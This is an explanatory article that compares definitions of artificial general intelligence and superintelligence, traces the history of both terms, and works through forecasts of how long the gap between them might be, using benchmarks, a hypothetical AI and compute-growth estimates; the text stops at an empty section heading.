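# Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence: the distinction, the time between them, and why AGI gets more attention

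## What AGI and superintelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far exceeds the best humans on virtually all of those tasks. No one has built a superintelligence, and people disagree about whether anyone has built an AGI. Many researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because an AI as able as a person could help develop better AI. Others expect the step to take decades.

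AGI and superintelligence both differ from narrow AI, which does one kind of job. A satellite navigation system, for example, finds a route across an unfamiliar city faster than any taxi driver but can do nothing else. An AGI would be more like a new colleague in an office. It could answer a customer's complaint, reconcile a month of invoices, learn the booking software and plan the office move, all about as well as an ordinary member of staff. A superintelligence might develop a working drug for an untreatable disease years before the best specialists would have found one, and it would also outdo the best engineers, barristers and diplomats at their own work.

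In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a much-quoted definition of the word as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters to them. This excludes machines that are only slightly better than a good professional, and machines that excel only in a specialty. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a study from the AI company Google DeepMind, applies the test of breadth to two of the company's systems. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, but neither counts as a superintelligence because each is superhuman in only one domain. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI risk, lists superintelligence beside a dozen other names for AI milestones and calls it "by far the highest bar".

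A system's breadth is therefore separate from its level of ability. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text), by contrast, were general but barely articulate. AGI requires breadth and ordinary human ability, while superintelligence requires breadth and ability far beyond the human level.

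In practice, no AI system will be exactly at human level. Researchers call the capabilities of current systems jagged, meaning that the same model is superhuman at some tasks and worse than an ordinary person at others. Genewein and colleagues infer that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things. A system would then first qualify as AGI when its weaker skills catch up with people's, and by that time its stronger ones may have been far ahead for years.

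### The vocabulary of forecasts

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI models, run them and experiment on them. Effective compute also accounts for better algorithms. A method that reaches the same result with half the computation counts as doubling the hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three trends. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation each year, spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, and algorithms have become about 3 times as efficient each year. Multiplying these gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10<sup>10</sup>, or ten billion.

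Each of the three factors is uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. Ten times the effective compute also doesn't make a system ten times as capable. Genewein and colleagues think exponential growth in effective compute could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in what the best systems can do, which is one reason informed people looking at the same trends disagree so much about dates.

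A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a named milestone. Takeoff is the rise in capability from about human level to superintelligence. A fast takeoff might last months and a slow one decades. Timelines and takeoff speeds can vary independently. One person may expect AGI only in 2050 and superintelligence a few months later, while another thinks AGI has already arrived and superintelligence is thirty years off. The gap is the interval between the first AGI and the first superintelligence.

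A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, so that people can compare an AI system with other systems or with humans. A median forecast is the middle one when a group's forecasts are sorted by date. If five people name 2027, 2028, 2031, 2040 and 2090, the median is 2031, but the average is 2043 because the 2090 forecast raises it. A single forecaster's median is the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, so a median of 2031 leaves a 50% chance that it happens later or never.

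### Where the words came from

The British statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" some thirty years before the earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so he expected such a machine to design better ones, and he called the resulting runaway progress an "intelligence explosion". He thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

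In the same year, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His prediction was wrong, and after several rounds of enthusiasm and disappointment, many researchers in the 1990s worked on narrow problems such as speech recognition and avoided talking about human-level machines.

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, was worried that new technologies would set off an arms race among the great powers. He used the phrase for machines that would match or exceed the brain in speed and complexity, reason with general knowledge, and take a person's place in almost any part of industry or war. He expected these machines to work without tiring, have direct access to databases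 and fast processors, and multiply without a twenty-year education for each copy. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability," he wrote. He also discussed the possibility that AI systems would improve themselves in an explosion of intelligence.

Gubrud's phrase did not catch on until Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, brought it into wider use. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that their working title was "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people working on other kinds of AI. He emailed friends to ask for a better title, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The inventor Ray Kurzweil already used "strong AI" for much the same thing. Goertzel disliked that term because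 it implied that existing systems were "weak", and because the philosopher John Searle had given it another meaning, about whether a program can have a mind. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

Springer published Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006) on 30 November 2006, with a copyright date of 2007, though Goertzel's account dates the book to 2005. A community formed around the name at about the same time. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), Goertzel described a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and a first full conference in Memphis in 2008, with another every year after that. The workshop showed him that many AI researchers already had ambitions to build AGI but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations.

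Bostrom used the word "superintelligence" well before his book of that title. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper he first wrote in the same year as Gubrud's, Bostrom (1998) applied it to an intellect far cleverer than the most gifted people at almost everything, including social skills and wisdom as well as scientific creativity. He left open whether it would be conscious and whether it would run on a computer or on living tissue. He did not count companies or the scientific community, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. He also argued that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI, but he was less sure of the dates. In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at under 50%.

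Bostrom's 2014 book brought the word "superintelligence" to a general audience. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, called the book a "dense meditation" and reported that it had become a best-seller.

### Human level in December 2026

For most of this history AGI was a distant prospect, but it no longer is. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI also judged Astra potentially able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance. Other AI models had played a significant role in supervising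 Astra's training.

Recent AI systems have done several things that very few people could do. Genewein and colleagues list examples, including a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can break down in finite time. AI has also proposed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about quantum speed-ups, written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. It has also translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

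Some researchers still do not call current systems AGI. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet or use so much computing power on simple queries. His objection concerns how a system learns rather than what it can do once it has learned. Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. His complaint would be stronger if AGI meant matching an accomplished researcher, but a machine that does a researcher's work faster hardly falls short of a typical person, at least on those tasks. By contrast, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that the language models of the time already were AGI, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Much of this disagreement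 is about what level of ability AGI requires. Genewein and colleagues, who set it at the median human on most cognitive tasks, consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

### The puzzle

Good, Gubrud, Bostrom and the people who made "AGI" a common term all wrote about machines that would go past the human level. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser. Yet AGI has had much more attention than superintelligence, and a great deal of the forecasting and argument since then has covered only when AGI will arrive and how it will affect jobs, science and security. If superintelligence comes a few years after AGI, a forecast that ends at AGI leaves out the larger event soon to follow. A government that had prepared for machines as able as its civil servants would then have little time to prepare for machines far abler than all of them. Genewein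 and colleagues suggest that societies should perhaps expect a series of great changes, rather than the single one that human-level AI is commonly imagined to bring.

The question of why AGI gets more attention rests on two uncertain assumptions, that superintelligence will follow AGI soon and that it matters more. If the gap is forty years, it is reasonable to think about AGI first. Even forecasters who expected a short gap may have had good practical reasons to stop at AGI.

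The imbalance has also narrowed. Google DeepMind has published a study of progress beyond AGI, co-written by Legg, who proposed the name "AGI" to Goertzel, and companies such as Meta and the start-up Safe Superintelligence have put "superintelligence" in the names of their laboratories. Anyone trying to explain the imbalance first needs to check how much of it remains, and counting words is not enough. Agüera y Arcas observes that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call ASI, so some of the debate that appears to stop at human level may already be about superintelligence.

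## Where the line between human level and superintelligence is drawn

People who agree about everything an AI system can do may still disagree about whether it is an AGI, because they have different tasks in mind, compare it with different people, or require it to outperform them by different margins. Any definition of AGI or superintelligence has to specify all three, and most short ones don't. Shane Legg, for instance, describes AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which leaves open which tasks and which people. The margin matters most for superintelligence, since "better than the best human" could mean slightly better or vastly better. Moving either threshold also changes when it is reached, and so the length of time between AGI and superintelligence.

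### The Levels of AGI grid

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, reviews nine earlier definitions and concludes that AGI needs both generality, meaning breadth, and performance, meaning ability measured against people. It combines the two in a grid with five levels of AI.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems at this level | General systems at this level |
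|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | Emerging AGI (ChatGPT in 2023) |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Smart speakers | Competent AGI |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | Expert AGI |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | Exceptional AGI |
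| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | Artificial superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so they would judge its written English against people who are fluent in English. Genewein and colleagues say that their AGI, set at the level of the median human, is the same as Competent AGI, but the two standards differ on any skill that most people lack. For example, almost any translation program can translate Finnish into Korean better than the median person, who cannot do it at all, but outperforming the median person who speaks both languages is much harder.

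Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, chose a third group, a representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. They propose testing ten mental faculties rather than jobs. These include perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, they would measure the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations, but one that falls far behind on a single faculty would probably fail at some things that most people can do.

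On the Levels grid, by contrast, a system needs to reach a given level only on "most" tasks. The tasks are mental rather than physical and include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues decline to give a figure for the required share, but they expect it to be very high and probably short of 100%, because people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent.

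The grid helps compare definitions of AGI, which can be up to three levels apart. Morris and colleagues place Legg's definition at Competent. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which fits Exceptional better. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who thought the language models of 2023 were already AGI, were describing Emerging AGI.

A system reaches the top of the grid if it outperforms every human by any margin. Bostrom's definition is stricter because it requires an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance. Morris and colleagues add that a superintelligence might also have abilities no person has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals.

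### Higher bars

Genewein and colleagues put superintelligence well above the top of the grid. To qualify, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must finish in about one year. A group of that size is comparable to a specialised research field or a large corporation. For 20,000 experts, ten years of work amounts to 200,000 person-years.

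The imagined experts have only the technology and textbooks of 2010. Genewein and colleagues added this condition because people become more capable as their tools improve, which raises any standard defined relative to them. Without the fixed date, in the extreme case, a group of experts could match any superintelligence by first building one and then giving it the problem.

They also considered a stricter test, which counts an AI as superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They call this "human obsolescence" and decided against it. It could set the bar far higher, because people working with a powerful AI may keep contributing long after the AI has overtaken them. They also thought the name was misleading, since people would still have to direct the AI towards results they find worthwhile.

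In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre sets a high standard for AGI. He argues that there is no single human level, because people differ enormously in their ability at any kind of mental work, and because an AI will be far above people in some respects and below them in others. He reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and can also learn new skills. No human meets this standard. Aguirre suggests imagining the ten most capable people you know of combined into one person, who also speaks a hundred languages and never tires. He calls a system at the average human level "weak" AGI and gives models from 2024 as examples. He defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms the collective expertise of humanity.

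Aguirre's full AGI is therefore close to what Morris and colleagues call superintelligence. An AI that narrowly beat the best expert at every mental task would be a superintelligence on the Levels grid and an AGI by Aguirre's definition, while Genewein and colleagues would place it between AGI and superintelligence. The forum post *Four Phases of AGI* responds to this confusion by splitting AGI into below-human, human-level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent phases.

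The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has largely replaced the term "AGI" with narrower milestones (AI Futures, 2025). One is Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To make this testable, the group counts a system as TED-AI if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after being dropped into the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

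For superintelligence, the group also gives a size for the margin. The AI's lead over the best humans must be twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Percentiles cannot express this, because every system that beats everybody is off the end of the scale. AI Futures therefore uses standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. On a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the median beats about 84% of people, and someone three above beats about 99.9%. If *s* is a performer's distance above the median in these units, the rule is:

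*s*<sub>ASI</sub> − *s*<sub>best</sub> = 2 × (*s*<sub>best</sub> − *s*<sub>median</sub>)

The median person is at zero by definition, so a superintelligence has to be three times as far above the median as the best human is. If the best human at some task is one in a million, or about 4.75 standard deviations above the median, the AI has to be about 14.3 standard deviations above it. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in 10<sup>45</sup> would be that good, and only about 10<sup>11</sup> people have ever lived. AI Futures recognizes that no real population extends so far and suggests imagining samples drawn from parallel Earths.

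The group also defines its "median professional" as the median of an imaginary workforce in which everyone who took the SAT, the American university entrance test, has trained for the job. Otherwise, the best practitioner's lead over the median would depend on who happened to apply, because some professions are small or attract weak candidates.

Measuring the gap in standard deviations gives "far better than the best humans" a precise meaning, but it would be hard to apply. Nobody knows whether human ability follows a bell curve at its extremes, and some tasks have a ceiling. In noughts and crosses, for example, no system can do better than a person who already plays perfectly.

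One proposal, *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025), relies much less on how far a system outperforms people. It ranks systems partly by how fast they improve themselves, measured as the growth in capability for each unit of resources that the AI chooses to use. It combines ten other qualities, such as planning, memory and autonomy, using a weighted geometric mean, so a zero on any one of them makes the combined score zero. Chojecki still uses people as a reference point, offering the performance of an expert team as one way to set the top of each quality's scale.

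### A measure without people in it

A definition could avoid the choice of comparison group by leaving humans out altogether. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to do this. They began from the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

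- π is the agent, meaning anything that chooses actions on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. It might be a game of chess or a puzzle.
- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could run and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
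- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight the environment gets. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ adds up the weighted rewards from all the environments, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion. An agent that earns 0.8 of the available reward in the 10-bit environment adds 0.8/1,024, or about 0.0008, to its score.

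Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that their measure rewards agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the data is the best one. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits these four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but people consider 10 the more intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler.

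The formula ranks some familiar machines sensibly. Deep Blue excelled at chess, a fairly complex environment, but would fail in nearly all others, so its score is very low. A crude program that remembers which actions have brought rewards before would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and always picks the action with the highest expected reward, has the maximum score. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would score, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling what our senses deliver. They wondered whether some learning algorithms might score nearly as well as people.

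Since Υ is a single number, it places intelligence on a continuum, and nothing in the formula changes when an agent passes the level of a median person or of a research field. Genewein and colleagues use this to justify defining AGI and ASI loosely. They argue that the two are widely separated stretches of the scale, so it isn't necessary to say exactly where each begins. Loose definitions are enough for discussing how AI might get from AGI to ASI, but forecasting the number of years between them requires choosing a specific point for each.

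However, nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To find K(μ), one would have to check whether any shorter program describes the environment. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones. The sum also covers infinitely many environments. In practice, researchers can only approximate Υ on a finite sample of environments. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition differs from a test. For example, if mathematicians defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

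The weighting of environments is a more serious problem. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. If simple environments do not deserve special weight, a different set of weights is equally legitimate and could rank the same agents differently. Choosing the weights would then reopen the question of which tasks count, because the weights determine how much each one counts. Genewein and colleagues mention restricting the measure to tasks of human interest, though a hard restriction would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI.

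### Faster, larger or better

Bostrom's 2014 book also distinguished three forms of superintelligence by how they surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, its overall performance must vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much cleverer, so it can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, just as people can do things that other animals cannot.

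*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, compares the forms of superintelligence to ways of being a better baker, such as baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. The forms suit different tasks. Someone working ten times as fast would find a fact online in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one, because the search is hard to divide up. Each form could eventually produce the others, though. For example, a very fast mind could spend its extra time designing a cleverer one. Bostrom therefore says that the forms differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach.

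Definitions differ in how much they count speed and numbers toward superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues include speed in their threshold and count millions of copies of an AI working together as a single ASI. A collection of AIs that were individually no better than good professionals could therefore qualify if it outperformed large groups of humans. The rows of the Levels grid measure only how well a system does a task, not how fast it works or how many copies there are. An AI that thought exactly as well as a median lawyer, but a thousand times faster, might be rated no higher than Competent at legal work if the test had no time limit.

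### Jagged capability

The line is harder to draw because an AI's abilities don't rise together. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how uneven they still are with 544 very easy questions that require no expertise. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers wrote questions that at least one of a panel of AI models had got wrong, and they kept a family only if at least three out of four people solved the original.

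Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They then used a stricter measure, the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on each of four tries, for sixteen correct answers in all. The top five averaged 86%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%. The weakest of the 18 scored 19%, though it almost always got at least one of the sixteen right.

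Visual perception errors, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers. Giving a model more time to reason helped little with these. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its consistency score rose by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 points on vision questions.

People and the models were good at different things. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. People found it easy to count objects and read text in images, which were among the models' weakest skills. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The two groups' figures come from different sets of questions, so only the order of difficulty is comparable.

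The exam is better evidence that AI's abilities are uneven than that AI is less dependable than people. It was designed to find questions that models fail, so it reveals their weak points but little about their average ability. Individual people answered the original questions in the final set correctly 91% of the time, and each person answered a question only once. At that rate, a person whose errors were independent would get sixteen out of sixteen only about 22% of the time. Real people's errors are surely not independent, but the best models may well be more consistent than an ordinary person, even on questions chosen to expose the models' failures.

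An AI becomes AGI only when its weakest skills reach human level, by which time it would be superhuman at many other tasks. The date of superintelligence also depends on whatever the AI does worst.

### One AI under four definitions

The choice of definition can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in 2030 a company has an AI called Larch, and that all human mental work falls into ten kinds. The scores below are in standard deviations above the median trained adult, and the best human in the world scores 4 at each kind of work.

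| Kind of work | Larch's score in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9 |
| Programming | 8 |
| Reviewing scientific literature | 7 |
| Translation | 6 |
| Legal drafting | 5 |
| Financial analysis | 5 |
| Medical diagnosis | 4.5 |
| Running a long project | 3 |
| Negotiation | 1 |
| Reading cluttered images | −0.5 |

Larch is better than any human at seven of the ten tasks and worse than the median at one. If "most", "virtually all" and "essentially all" tasks each mean nine out of ten, Larch's rating depends on its second-lowest score, which is 1, for negotiation, or about the 84th percentile. This makes Larch a Competent AGI on the Levels grid, just short of Expert, and an AGI by Genewein and colleagues' definition. It is not a full AGI by Aguirre's definition or a TED-AI by AI Futures' definition, because the best human negotiators are far better than it is. If every score had to be above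 the median, Larch would fail because of its score for images.

The required share of tasks matters as much as the comparison group. If eight out of ten tasks were enough, the deciding score would be 3, and Larch would rate as Exceptional on the grid. If seven were enough, the deciding score would be 4.5, above the best human, and Larch would already be a superintelligence. Morris and colleagues left this share open, and in this example it changes Larch's rating by three levels.

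Now suppose that every score rises by 1 a year, and had been doing so before 2030. Larch first became a Competent AGI in 2029, when its negotiation score reached 0. It was already better than the best human at four kinds of work that year and level with the best at two more. To place the definitions that involve large groups, one more assumption is necessary: that the combined experts perform like one person with a score of 8. (AI Futures' bar for superintelligence is three times the best human's score, or 12.)

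| Definition | AGI, or the nearest milestone | Superintelligence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 2029 (Competent AGI) | 2033 | 4 years |
| Genewein and colleagues | 2029 | 2037 | 8 years |
| Keep the Future Human | 2033 (full AGI) | 2037 | 4 years |
| AI Futures | 2033 (TED-AI) | 2041 | 8 years |

Larch is the same in every row. The gap changes again when people take their definition of AGI from one source and their definition of superintelligence from another, as they easily do in conversation. Someone who uses Aguirre's definition of AGI and the Levels grid's definition of superintelligence will find almost no gap, because both arrive in 2033. Someone who uses Competent AGI and AI Futures' definition of superintelligence will find a gap of twelve years.

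The steady rise of one point a year is the least realistic part of the example. If Larch's scores had begun to rise by ten points a year once it became an AGI, superintelligence would have followed within about five months on the Levels grid, ten months by Genewein and colleagues' definition, and fourteen months by AI Futures' definition. The choice of definition therefore matters little to people who expect progress to speed up that much after AGI, but it can change the expected gap between AGI and superintelligence by a decade for people who expect progress to stay slow.

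## Why human level is not a natural stopping point

An AI could pass from human level to superintelligence without helping to design a better AI. The human brain had to fit inside a skull and run on food, and computers face neither constraint. Bostrom made this case in 2009, in an answer to a question from the website Edge. He thought nobody could say whether human-level machines were decades or centuries away, but he expected that the step from there to superintelligence "is likely to be much quicker". An AI that repeatedly improved itself was one way this might happen, but he also listed advantages that any machine intelligence would have, such as artificial neurons that can work a million times faster than biological ones, and copies that start with everything their predecessors learned.

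### What speed and copying add

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow as computers improve. A hypothetical AGI that does the work of one competent patent examiner can illustrate their combined effect. The job is to read an application, search for similar earlier inventions and decide whether the claimed invention is new.

Today's language models can read several books in seconds, so the AI examiner could read every earlier patent in its field for each application, while a person would have to choose a few. More computing power would also let it reason faster, by running each step more quickly or following many lines of thought at once. At ten times human speed, it would do a year's work in about five weeks. Its working memory could hold far more of a case than a person's can, and current models already remember large parts of the internet.

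The program also doesn't depend on any particular machine. When the patent office buys faster computers, the program can run on them and keep its skills, whereas a person can't move to a faster brain. The office can also copy the program exactly, including everything it has learned. It could run a thousand copies during a busy month, pause nine hundred of them afterwards, and restart them later with nothing forgotten.

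The copies can pool their experience too. Suppose a human examiner decides 100 applications a year, or 4,000 in a forty-year career. A thousand copies at that pace would decide 100,000 a year. If developers trained all of them on the combined record, each copy would gain the experience of 25 careers every year. Identical copies can also share the numerical adjustments that training makes to a model. Shared records are not always as good as first-hand experience, though, because a learner that studies others' decisions may not learn what effects its own decisions would have.

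Apart from the pooled experience, none of this gives the AI an idea that a competent examiner could not have had with enough time. But the AI would be unlike any human examiner, because it would have read everything, could work through the night and could be in a thousand places at once. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would amount to superintelligence.

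AI systems may also have some weaknesses. Giving a current model more computation per question improves its performance only up to a point. Biological brains may be more energy efficient, since analog computation could in principle use less power than digital. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has argued that people think in deep abstractions partly because they communicate so slowly. A machine that can exchange data quickly might never need to develop them.

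### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the path to superintelligence as a formal argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

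1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He called these time frames conservative, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

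Chalmers supported premise 1 by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave intelligently. Some philosophers reply that the brain does things no ordinary computer can. Chalmers answered that, in that case, engineers could build an artificial system that uses the same processes, since the argument does not require an ordinary computer.

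Premise 2 matters more for what happens after AGI. Chalmers's support for it, summarised in Alignment Forum's *extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence*, depends on an extendible method, meaning a way of building intelligent systems that people can easily improve to build more intelligent ones. If the first AI comes from such a method, people can extend the method and get AI+. Those later steps follow almost from the definition, so the main question is whether the first AI will come from an extendible method. According to The New Atlantis (2009), Chalmers said in a talk that biological reproduction and brain emulation are not extendible. Parents can produce a human-level intelligence without knowing how to produce a greater one, and a perfect copy of a brain would be no cleverer than the original.

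Developers have already extended the method behind today's models many times. As Genewein and colleagues describe, performance has often risen predictably with model size and the amount of data and computing power used in training. Nobody knows how far past human level this trend will continue, but premise 2 requires only that it doesn't stop at human level.

Unlike the first two premises, premise 3 relies on a feedback loop in which AI+ is better than people at designing AI and uses that ability to build better AI. Someone who doubts this feedback can still accept the first two premises and expect AI+. On the Levels of AGI grid, a system that outperforms every human is already a superintelligence.

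After hearing Chalmers present the argument, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's 2010 paper does define them, but only by assuming that a single measure of intelligence can rank any two systems, which he acknowledged was a simplification. It is a large simplification for systems with jagged abilities, which may be better than the best human at algebra and worse than a child at counting mugs.

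Chalmers also treated speed and intelligence as separate. On his view, a thousand fast copies of the patent examiner would be no closer to AI+ than one slow copy, though they might be much closer to superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it.

### Three years of growth

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Suppose a company can run 10,000 copies of the first AGI. If the trend continues and all the new capacity goes to running that same AGI, the company can run about 100,000 copies after one year, a million after two and ten million after three.

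The result is very sensitive to the yearly rate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware and algorithms alone, with no growth in spending, would give at least fourfold growth a year. They also cite a newer estimate that algorithms become six times as efficient each year, rather than three times, and a calculation by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that the AI population could grow about 25-fold a year.

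| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth over three years | Copies after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth in spending | 4× | 64× | 640,000 |
| Genewein and colleagues' estimate | 10× | 1,000× | 10 million |
| The same estimate before rounding | 11.25× | 1,424× | 14 million |
| Algorithms improve 6× a year | 22.5× | 11,391× | 114 million |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's rate | 25× | 15,625× | 156 million |

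Small errors in these estimates compound quickly. If the true values of all three factors (hardware, spending and algorithms) were 20% lower than estimated, effective compute would grow about 190-fold in three years. If they were all 20% higher, it would grow about 7,300-fold. Growth in spending is probably the hardest of the three to sustain.

The assumption that all the new capacity goes to copies of one model is a weaker part of the calculation. Developers also need computing power for training and experiments, and a better model may need more of it to run. If the AGI's successor needed 100 times as much computation per copy, a thousandfold increase in capacity would allow only ten times as many copies. The threefold figure for algorithms comes mainly from measurements of training, though researchers have found similar gains in running models over a shorter period.

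The first AGI might be so expensive that cheaper computation would take years to matter. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if costs fall fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would still cost almost $16 million in three years, but about $250,000 in six and just under $1,000 in ten.

The number of copies is not a measure of how clever the group is. Ten million copies working at human speed would do ten million person-years of work annually, fifty times the 200,000 person-years that Genewein and colleagues use to illustrate their threshold for superintelligence. But that threshold requires expert work on a single problem, and ten million copies of a median person would not have a physicist's expertise. Some problems also can't be divided among many workers at once.

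Adding members can make a group worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. A team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The bots varied in quality, so this is weak evidence about a team of copies of the best one. Identical copies may instead all make the same mistakes. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of near-identical AIs can gain from working together.

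### How long AI took to cross the human range

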